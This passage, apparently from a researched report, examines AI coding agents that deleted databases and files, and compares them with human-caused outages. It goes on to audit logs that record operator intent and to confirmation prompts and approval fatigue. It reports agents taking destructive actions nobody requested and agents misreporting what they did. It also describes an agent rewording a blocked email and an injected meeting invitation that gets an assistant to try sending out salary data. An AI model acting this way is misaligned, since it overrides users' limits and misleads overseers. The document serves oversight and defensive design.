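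The damage at PocketOS, and probably at AWS, required both the model's choices and the system's permissions. Operators usually have more control over the permissions. The DataTalks.Club case doesn't fit either side's argument well, because the agent gave good advice about separate setups and the operator rejected it. About an hour later, while the operator watched, the agent made the substitution that caused the damage.

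### When people type the exact command

Fixed commands have also caused major outages. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer following an established procedure tried to remove a small number of servers from S3, Amazon's file storage service. The engineer entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended. Two subsystems that S3 depends on had to restart completely. The service was disrupted for about four hours in Amazon's northern Virginia region, and many websites that kept their files there stopped working. Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

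Four weeks earlier, on 31 January, an engineer at the code-hosting site GitLab was trying to repair a standby database server that had stopped copying the main one. The engineer meant to empty the standby's data folder but ran the deletion on the main server, and stopped it after a second or two, when about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab's regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing. The company restored a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier and permanently lost the database changes made since then, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

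Exact control failed at S3 because the engineer entered the wrong input, and at GitLab because the engineer was mistaken about the system's state, a classic mode error. The GitLab accident closely resembles the one at DataTalks.Club. In both cases, someone wanted a cleanup, the command reached the wrong target and the expected backups were missing. An operator who typed `terraform destroy` by hand with the old state file loaded would have lost the same DataTalks.Club database.

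GitLab also fared worse than the owners in the agent cases, because it permanently lost some of its data. So going back to typed commands would not have protected anyone from wrong targets or untested backups. In 2017 Amazon also made the kind of repair that Madden and Crane want now, a limit in the tool that applies no matter who gives the command.

The SaaStr and PocketOS accidents differ from the two in 2017 because Lemkin and Crane had not decided to remove anything, whereas both engineers in 2017 had and then removed too much or the wrong thing. A command line does nothing until a person, or a script that a person wrote, issues a command, so an operator cannot delete a database by asking for help with a login. Letting an agent choose the action adds this type of accident to the older ones.

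People may also be better at limiting the damage. Abdelwahab argues, without offering data, that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and can make things worse. The GitLab engineer did stop within seconds and saved a little of the data. At PocketOS, one call deleted the entire volume, so stopping quickly would not have helped.

### Later losses, and the silence from industry

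Similar reports involving newer models continued through 2026. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

In September a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, folders that are really links to other folders. In November a law professor who wanted some pages renumbered lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. However, Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted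 Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, says that Dropbox still had the earlier versions.

There seems to be no comparable public case in industrial control. CISA's guidance cites none, and the well-known incidents all involve software companies or people's own files. One likely reason is that few plants let a language model write to live equipment. Interlocks would also block some dangerous commands.

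Plants may also have had failures that never became public. A software founder who loses a database may post about it within a day, partly to get the hosting company's attention. A manufacturer that spoils a batch of parts has no such incentive, and its investigators may record a wrong set point as an operator's mistake. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that plants are safe. The lessons from databases would apply only in part to an accident at a plant, because restoring a backup can't undo an injury or repair a burst pipe.

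### Why lists of incidents give no rates

Several organisations collect AI failures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The number sounds alarming, but it can't show how risky agents are. If people run *N* agent sessions, a fraction *p* of them cause damage and a fraction *r* of the damaging ones become public, the number of known cases is about

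*n* = *N* × *p* × *r*.

A list of incidents gives only *n*, the number of public cases. Nobody outside the companies that run the agents knows *N*, the total number of sessions, and probably nobody knows *r*, the share of damaging sessions that become public. If *r* were one in ten, 188 public cases would mean damage in about one session in 530 if there had been a million sessions, but only about one in 530,000 if there had been a billion.

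The fraction of incidents that becomes public also depends on who suffers the loss. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all had an audience and chose to write about their losses. The AWS disruption became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Growing interest from journalists can raise *r* from one year to the next, so a longer list of incidents doesn't prove that agents have become more destructive.

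Entries can also be wrong about the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, is dated 7 March, nine days after the deletion at DataTalks.Club. It says that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, although AWS had restored the database on 27 February. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit is more careful and uses "reportedly" for the main claims, but its title still refers to a loss of production data that SaaStr later recovered.

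Compilers of incident lists sometimes can't tell whether a case belongs. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a television season weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) cites a newspaper's sources as saying that the company had given an AI agent access to its server. The broadcaster's programme director blamed the "human factor" and a failed backup, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Both accounts could be true if an employee gave an agent a bad instruction, so compilers could reasonably include the case or leave it out.

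Comparing agents with people requires the same figures for both, including how many commands each group ran on similar systems. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which The Decoder also reports. A company that logs its engineers' and agents' changes is well placed to measure this, but Amazon gave no figures.

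## Can a log show what was meant as well as what was done?

A company that logs every change its agents make can't count their mistakes unless it knows what people asked for. If an agent deletes a database, the log entry looks the same whether someone ordered the deletion or only wanted help with a login. The investigators of the Strasbourg crash had a similar problem.

Most system logs record only what was executed. When people enter commands themselves, the log is also fairly good evidence of what they decided. With a language front end, the model chooses the command, so the log records the model's choice under a software account. To record the operator's intent as well, the builders have to save material from earlier in the process, including the operator's words, the rest of the model's input and the confirmation prompt the operator approved.

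### One wrong command in two logs

Suppose an operator on a coating line says, "Reduce the temperature by 10 percent, the coating is blistering." The set point is 80 °C. The model drops the minus sign, as some models did in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, and the front end displays "Adjust temperature by 10 percent?" The operator answers yes, and the set point rises to 88 °C.

A conventional log might hold one line about this:

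`09:14:07 account=frontend WRITE temperature old=80 new=88 OK`

Everything in the line is correct, but an investigator with nothing else could easily conclude that somebody on the morning shift decided to raise the temperature.

A linked log has an entry for each stage, and every entry carries the same request number.

| Stage | Entry for request 4471 |
|---|---|
| Person | Operator 17, logged in at panel 3 |
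| Words | Audio clip and transcript: "Reduce the temperature by 10 percent, the coating is blistering" |
| Context and model | Model version and settings, system prompt, earlier messages, temperature reading of 80 |
| Proposed tool call | Adjust "temperature" by +10 percent |
| Approval | Question shown: "Adjust temperature by 10 percent?" Answer: yes, at 09:14:05 |
| Command | Write 88 to "temperature", from the front end's account, on behalf of operator 17 |
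| Resulting state | Set point 88 at 09:14:07, measured temperature 88 at 09:21 |

With both logs in hand, an investigator could answer these questions:

| Question | Conventional log | Linked log |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | Set point, from 80 to 88, at 09:14:07 | The same, plus the later temperature |
| Whose request was it? | Unknown | Operator 17's, if nobody else was using the login |
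| Did the operator misspeak, or did the speech recogniser mishear? | Unknown | Neither, since the audio and transcript both contain "reduce" |
| Did the model mistranslate the request? | Unknown | Yes, it proposed +10 |
| Did the operator approve a rise? | Unknown | The operator approved a question that gave no direction |
| Why did the model drop the sign? | Unknown | Unknown |

The linked log shows that the error occurred in the translation step. It also shows that the confirmation question left out whether the temperature would go up or down, a second fault that nobody was looking for. A log that recorded only "approved: yes" would have hidden this omission and made the operator look responsible for the rise.

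Ordinary software has to write these entries as each stage happens. If the model wrote the log, it could record a stage as complete when it was not.

### What designers mean by "intent"

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists seven things to log for each tool call. The first is "invocation intent", the task, prompt or instruction that connects the call to a purpose a person approved. The others are the authority for the call, its inputs, its outputs, the chain of delegation at that moment, the decision of any rule or approver, and links showing which data led to which action.

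Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a working recorder whose entries have eight fields. It covers much of the same ground and also stores the approval question as the person saw it. Its first field is also called "intent", but it holds the tool call that the model proposed. For the coating line, Surapani and colleagues' field would contain "Reduce the temperature by 10 percent", while Bindschaedler and colleagues' would contain +10 percent. A record of the proposed call helps to spot a difference between what the model proposed and what ran, but it can't reveal that the model mistranslated the instruction. A manager who buys a product because it "records intent" should find out which of the two it stores.

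The links between data and actions matter most when the model has read something besides the request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this kind of record, recommends tracing each argument in a tool call back to its source and each result forward to whatever used it. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address, and the assistant proposes to look up the salary and email it. In their design, software blocks both calls and logs the rule that applied and the source of the instruction. Without the source, the log would show the user's assistant trying to send out salary data, and the user would be the obvious suspect.

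Longer tasks need a record of how the plan changed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links one tool call to the user's session, the current plan and the permission the agent used. The entry also records how many times the agent has revised the plan since the user approved it. If the user approved "delete the duplicates" and the agent then revised its plan three times, an investigator would have good reason to ask whether the approval still covered the deletion.

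Regulators and developers increasingly use the term "auditability" for the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and check an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. They disagree about whether this includes the model's written reasoning. Under some guidance, developers should keep that reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be covered by a supplier's ban on customers logging it.

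### Coverage and fidelity

A log can be long and still be useless. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures that separate missing events from missing details. Suppose a task involves *N* actions that matter to an auditor, and the log contains at least something about *n* of them. The action coverage rate is

*ACR* = *n* / *N*.

For each action *i* in the log, let *m*ᵢ be the number of fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect and *k*ᵢ the number of those fields that the log preserves. Record fidelity is the average share preserved:

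*RF* = (1/*n*) Σ *k*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ.

Suppose the coating request leads to four actions: reading the set point, getting approval, making the adjustment and reading the set point again. Suppose also that an auditor needs five fields for each action.

| Log | What it preserves | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's log | Four of five fields for the adjustment, nothing about the rest | 1/4 = 25% | 4/5 = 80% |
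| List of tool names | One of five fields for every action | 4/4 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Linked log | Every field for every action | 100% | 100% |

An auditor needs both the fidelity and coverage scores. The controller's log scores well on fidelity because the formula averages only over actions that appear in the log. The list of tool names has perfect coverage, but an auditor could reconstruct almost nothing from it.

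Perfect scores on both measures don't guarantee a record of what the operator meant. Nian and colleagues let each organisation decide which actions matter, and their examples include tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals, but not the operator's request. A plant that used that list unchanged could score 100 percent on both measures without recording anything the operator said. The plant can fix this by adding the request to its list.

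A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If a plant requires a person to approve every increase in temperature, and the log has no approval field, the auditor can't tell whether the plant complied. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third verdict, "undecidable", and prove that recording more events of the same kind never resolves it. An empty approval field is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. The log needs an explicit entry for "no approval requested".

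Full records of individual actions can still mislead if the log omits failed attempts. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a rule had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor would need those steps to tell an ordinary email from one that the agent had reworded to get past the rule.

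### How existing systems compare

Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier research tools and frameworks against five things an audit needs: the action, its context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. None covered all five, and only two protected the records against undetected changes.

The researchers also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These figures are weak evidence about logs, because the scanner checked for security flaws, not missing fields. The argument is that a project without basic input checks probably doesn't keep trustworthy records either, which is plausible but indirect. The researchers also used their own scanner. When they ran a later version on the assistant OpenClaw,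 their automated review classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

Yu (2026) offers more direct evidence in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, though from only one project. Yu searched the code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files, and found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Code dealing with human approval appeared in 17 files, only one of them in the module built for approvals. The framework had a standard way of reporting events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote log messages directly. Because the approval code was so scattered, two approvals could easily leave different traces, or one could leave none.

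None of these studies measured coverage or fidelity in a working plant, hospital or company. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system, and they looked only at open-source projects. Commercial products may keep better records that outsiders can't see.

### How a shared account hides the person

If eight operators share a front end with a single login, as in Hofmann and colleagues' design, investigators can tell from the controller's log only that one of the eight gave a command. They can compare the time of the command with the shift roster, but that won't identify the operator if two people were working at once.

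Commercial agent platforms can have the same gap. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. The agent works under a service role, a set of permissions that belongs to software, so the log can link each call to that role but not to the person who requested it. They found a similar gap in a standard setup for connecting models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, where the login token doesn't identify who made the request.

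They call this the attribution gap, and argue that such a call is more dangerous than one with no login because it passes every formal check and so looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity software company Strata, in which only 28 percent of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The survey relied on self-reports, and one of its sponsors sells products that address the problem.

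Builders can close much of the gap by passing the operator's identity along with the request, so that the final entry reads "front end, on behalf of operator 17". The Saint-Luc assistant and the Lightfall beamline software already work with each user's own login. Where a controller accepts only one login, the front end has to preserve the link by storing the request number beside each command. Preserving it is harder when one company's agent delegates work to another's, because each company can usually verify only its own part of the chain.

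### Why a confession is poor evidence of cause

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced an apology that its user called a confession, and Replit's agent also explained what it had done. A language model produces such statements by prediction, like any other text, though people naturally treat them as testimony.

Suppose the operator on the coating line asks, "Why did you raise the temperature?" The model receives the question and the earlier conversation, including the request and the tool call. It can infer from these that the sign was wrong, and a likely answer is "I misread your instruction." But the front end stored no record of the calculation that led to +10, so the model cannot look it up. The model may repeat parts of that calculation internally when it processes the conversation again, but its explanation will not necessarily describe them.

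An investigator can test this by giving the conversation to a different model and asking the same question. The second model can write an equally fluent first-person apology, although it had no part in the event. If the supplier updates the model between the incident and the interview, the investigator ends up questioning a different model by accident.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent writes that it found a password in a certain file, an investigator can open the file. The investigator should then rely on the file and the log rather than the agent's account, which may be wrong even about simple facts, as Replit's agent was about rollback.

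Reasoning a model wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence, because that text was part of the input when the model produced the tool call and could have influenced the call. But the model may have left out whatever mattered most. An organisation that keeps this text should label it as model output and store it separately from the record of what happened.

### Why running the request again may not settle it

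An engineer investigating a fixed control can press the button again. With a language front end, a second run may go differently because of randomness in the output, a longer message history, a new model version or a changed temperature. Even with the randomness off, a server that processes several customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so the totals can differ slightly, occasionally enough to change the model's next word.

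Suppose the model drops the minus sign in 2 percent of attempts at this request. If an engineer runs it 20 times, the chance of seeing no error is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. Twenty correct runs would therefore be only weak evidence that the model did not cause the error. A run that dropped the sign would show that the model can make this mistake, but not that it did so at 09:14.

Saved context makes the test much better, since the engineer can give the same model version the same prompt, history and readings. The engineer should connect the model to a simulator, not to the oven. But if the log already contains the tool call from 09:14, the engineer doesn't need a rerun to find out what the model proposed. Reruns are more useful for estimating how often the error will happen again.

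Missing records are hard to replace. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote a passage. It attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly, but only 22 to 24 percent after the researchers removed every label identifying the agents. The method works only if someone set it up beforehand, and it can't recover what the operator asked for.

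### Protecting the record from later changes

A log that its owner can edit is weak evidence in a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each entry *e*ᵢ includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*e*ᵢ.prev = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone later changes "+10" to "−10" in entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An attacker could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the system also publishes a single fingerprint for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. In tests on simulated workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal investigations, they recommend fingerprints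 and storage that nobody can overwrite.

These methods protect what the recorder received, even if it was wrong. If the speech recogniser transcribes "reduce" as "increase", the chain will preserve the error, which is a good reason to keep the audio. An attacker who takes over the computer can also write false new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that every event reaches the recorder.

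*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) addresses part of that last problem with a mathematical proof. In its design, every decision to approve, reject or escalate an action adds exactly one entry to the log, and no other step can change the log. The guarantee covers programs written within the framework. It wouldn't cover a set point change that a technician makes at the panel, and it can't show whether an operator understood what they approved.

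### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant logging rules. As Surapani and colleagues summarise it, Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it operated, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs. The text the EU adopted in 2024 generally set a minimum retention period of six months.

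These duties don't apply yet. They would have begun in August 2026 for many systems, but Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, intervened. It took effect on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

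- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some systems in critical infrastructure, employment and public services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

The EU has taken factory machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amending law. The European Commission must instead write the same requirements, including those on logs, into the separate law on machinery.

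Many language front ends may fall outside the high-risk category. Surapani and colleagues point out that a system used in a listed field isn't automatically high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or only prepare work for a person. A supplier could argue that translating a request into a command is such a task, though the argument would be weaker if the system can also choose the action.

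21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records that companies keep under US Food and Drug Administration rules, such as drug manufacturing records. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete a record, and new entries must not obscure old ones. An electronic signature must belong to one person, and the signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

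The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is less specific and doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It requires hospitals and other covered organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to give each user a unique identifier. Surapani and colleagues observe that audit rules of this kind assume a single application, but an agent's work may leave traces in several.

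Industrial standards concentrate on security events. CIP-007, part of the mandatory security standards for the North American power grid, covers logins, failed access attempts and malicious code. It also requires utilities to identify who has access to shared accounts, which narrows down who could have used an account on a particular occasion but doesn't show who did. A companion standard, CIP-010, requires them to authorise and document changes to a system's baseline configuration. IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for industrial control systems, specifies that event records include the time, source, type and result.

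None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to keep the operator's original words, the model's interpretation of them or the wording of the approval question. Part 11 comes closest because it requires the meaning of a signature to be recorded. But a signature marked "approval" beneath "Adjust temperature by 10 percent?" would meet that requirement even though the question omits the direction of the change.

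Future standards could require logs to record intent. The AI Act requires outcomes such as traceability but doesn't prescribe a log format, and technical standards will supply much of the detail. By October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. For now, an organisation that wants a record of intent has to specify one itself.

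### Privacy, volume and cost

Privacy is the most serious practical objection to recording so much. A linked log from a hospital would contain patients' details and clinicians' voices, and one from a factory would let managers monitor everything operators say to the machine. Such logs would also attract thieves. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping every word in case it matters later.

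Some technical measures can limit the intrusion on privacy. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the sensitive content, store it apart from the chain of fingerprints, and give each event its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. This works when the owner cooperates, but a court order for the key to a whole batch would open every event in it. An organisation could also delete recordings after a set period unless someone has reported an incident, but it would lose the evidence for errors that take months to surface, as a wrong drug order might. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

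Volume is easier to manage. A plant that handles 5,000 requests a day and saves 20 kilobytes of text and 40 kilobytes of compressed audio for each would store 300 megabytes a day, or about 110 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds 512 bytes per event, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. Agents that read long documents thousands of times a day would need far more space, though the log can store each document once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

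Finding the right log entry can be harder than storing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of structured fields with plain text searches of the log. When they looked for decisions by safety rules, every result from the structured search was relevant, compared with 1.3 percent of results from the text search, or about one in 77.

Recording added little delay and expense in the available tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Aegis, software by Nian and colleagues that checks and logs each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 thousandths of a second. A language model usually takes at least a second to answer, so an operator wouldn't notice either delay. Both teams tested their own prototypes, and their figures don't include connecting a recorder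 to old plant equipment or paying people to review what it collects.

### Words are only evidence of intent

The most fundamental objection is that a log can record exactly what someone said without showing what they meant. The operator who asked for "10 percent" may have wanted 72 °C, or just a lower temperature. People misspeak, repeat a phrase out of habit and answer yes to questions they haven't read.

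Surapani and colleagues note that a signed record can prove that somebody used a particular key, which current technology does reliably, but not that the person understood and wanted the specific result. They argue that more cryptography won't change this. The problem is greatest when someone approves a general goal and an agent chooses the steps. If someone signs "fix the login problem" and the agent deletes something to do it, the signature is genuine but doesn't show that the signer wanted the deletion.

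Investigators have always had to infer intent from words and circumstances, and better evidence narrows the possibilities. On the coating line, the word "reduce" and the remark about blistering make it very unlikely that the operator wanted 88 °C, a possibility the conventional log leaves open. This evidence could help the plant decide whether to retrain the operator or repair the front end.

A recorded approval may be the weakest evidence of intent in the audit trail, even though it looks like proof. It is most useful when the log also preserves the exact question, the values on the screen and how long the person took to answer. An operator who approved "Raise temperature from 80 to 88 °C" after ten seconds probably intended the change, but an operator who answered forty such questions in a minute probably didn't read them.

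## Does asking the operator to confirm prevent these errors?

A confirmation prompt gives the operator a last chance to stop a wrong command, but it helps only if it shows what is wrong and the operator still reads it. Designers can choose among four checks, which expose different errors.

| Check | Example | Error it can expose | Error it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prompt | "Delete this volume?" | An action nobody asked for | The wrong target, if the prompt doesn't name it |
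| Read-back of the interpreted command | "Adjust motor speed by +10" | A wrong sign, number, unit or variable | The operator's mistaken belief about the current speed |
| Preview of the effects | "Motor speed: 50 now, 60 after" | A wrong starting state or too wide a scope | Anything outside the preview, such as a technician's arm |
| Clarifying question | "Lower humidity from 50 percent to 45, or to 40?" | A request with two readings | A misreading that the model doesn't treat as doubtful |

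*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate software through its screens, distinguishes previewing a whole plan from confirming a single step. A plan preview interrupts the operator once, but the agent may depart from the plan later. Confirming each step covers the action about to run but interrupts the operator far more often.

### A fluent question about the wrong command

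Suppose a motor is running at 50 and the operator types "Reduce speed by 10". The model drops the minus sign, so its tool call would add 10. The front end holds the call and asks the operator to approve it. It could ask in three ways.

| What the screen displays | What a careful operator could notice |
|---|---|
| "I'll reduce the motor speed by 10. Shall I go ahead?" | Nothing |
| Function: adjust. Variable: motor speed. Amount: +10 | The plus sign |
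| Motor speed: 50 now, 60 after | The speed will rise |

The model's input includes the operator's own words, so it can write a paraphrase that matches the request while the tool call contradicts it. Someone who knows that the adjust function takes its direction from the sign can spot the error in the exact parameters, and anyone who can compare two numbers can spot it in the before-and-after values.

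Showing the motor's current and resulting values can also reveal an earlier mistake. If an earlier error left the motor at 60 and the operator, believing it is at 50, asks to lower it by 10, a confirmation that shows only the amount −10 will look correct. One that shows "60 now, 50 after" lets the operator see that the motor was not at 50.

Ordinary software should therefore build the display from the tool call and a fresh reading of the system's current state, then run exactly the call it displayed. A model's own account is a poor substitute. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company tried a web-browsing agent. One of them, ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

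### Read-backs between pilots and controllers

Air traffic control has long relied on read-backs, in which the pilot repeats a controller's radio instruction and the controller listens for differences. With a language front end, the software would repeat the operator's instruction and the operator would check for differences.

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Controllers issued 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly (0.77 percent). Eight of the errors involved radio frequencies and one involved an altitude. Controllers corrected seven errors and missed two (22 percent), so about one instruction in 585 ended with an uncorrected read-back error. A 1993 study found nearly the same error rate, 0.76 percent, but controllers missed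 11 percent of the errors. Nine errors are too few to estimate precisely the share that controllers miss, which could be from about 3 to 60 percent.

This record is encouraging, and a front end could copy two features of the procedure. Pilots repeat the actual values, and the controller already knows which value to expect.

A read-back can't catch an instruction that was wrong from the start. Lennertz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same centre, in which 14 percent of the causes given for lost radio contact were controllers issuing the wrong frequency. A pilot who repeats the wrong frequency accurately still passes the check. Read-backs can also fail. The aviation news outlet AIN (2008) reported that read-back was a contributing factor in 30 percent of 256 official reports of errors by control towers. Those reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't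 give an overall failure rate for read-backs.

### Warnings that clinicians override

Order entry software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and usually lets them continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts.

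Many of those overrides were correct. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected judged between 29 and 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts. Clinicians who dismiss such warnings are responding sensibly to a bad warning system, but they may also dismiss the relevant ones.

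*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Whether they accepted a reminder seems to have depended more on the number of reminders and their repetition than on how long they had known it. Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. There was less support for the common explanation that clinicians get used to a warning and stop noticing it, because when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not steadily decline over the following months.

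The best trial of a confirmation step tested whether it prevents orders for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group had no extra check. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue, while the third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. The click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and the typing by 40 percent.

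Typing probably worked better because a clinician can click without reading but has to look up or recall the details to type them. The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled and soon re-entered for another patient, so the trial measured mistakes that clinicians noticed themselves. It may not show how well either check prevents mistakes that nobody notices.

An emergency department in the Bronx tried a similar typing step, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35 percent fewer near misses over eight weeks. According to the same article, the step took 6.2 seconds per session, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system, compared with 6.6 seconds in Adelman and colleagues' trial. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. Typing the details before each of 100,000 orders, at 6.6 seconds each, would take about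 183 hours and prevent about 23 errors, or roughly eight hours of clinicians' time per error. The actual time is lower because one session can cover several orders.

Displaying identifying information may work as well as asking for confirmation. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 percent lower odds of these errors at a children's hospital system when the record included the patient's photograph. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also linked photographs to fewer errors, with no added time, across more than 2.5 million orders. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients without one may differ in other ways. Still, a server team could easily try an equivalent, such as a permanent coloured banner naming the connected database.

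### How people answer an agent's prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were harmless.

A better test of confirmation is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop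 paying close attention to what they approve.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so the owner of a live database might catch more of the commands. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most confirmation prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But the testers caught only one in seven, so the conclusion would hold even if the figures were considerably biased.

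Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

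Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

| How the system chose when to ask | Average prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when the system asked |
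|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| When a model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 46% |
| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 67% |

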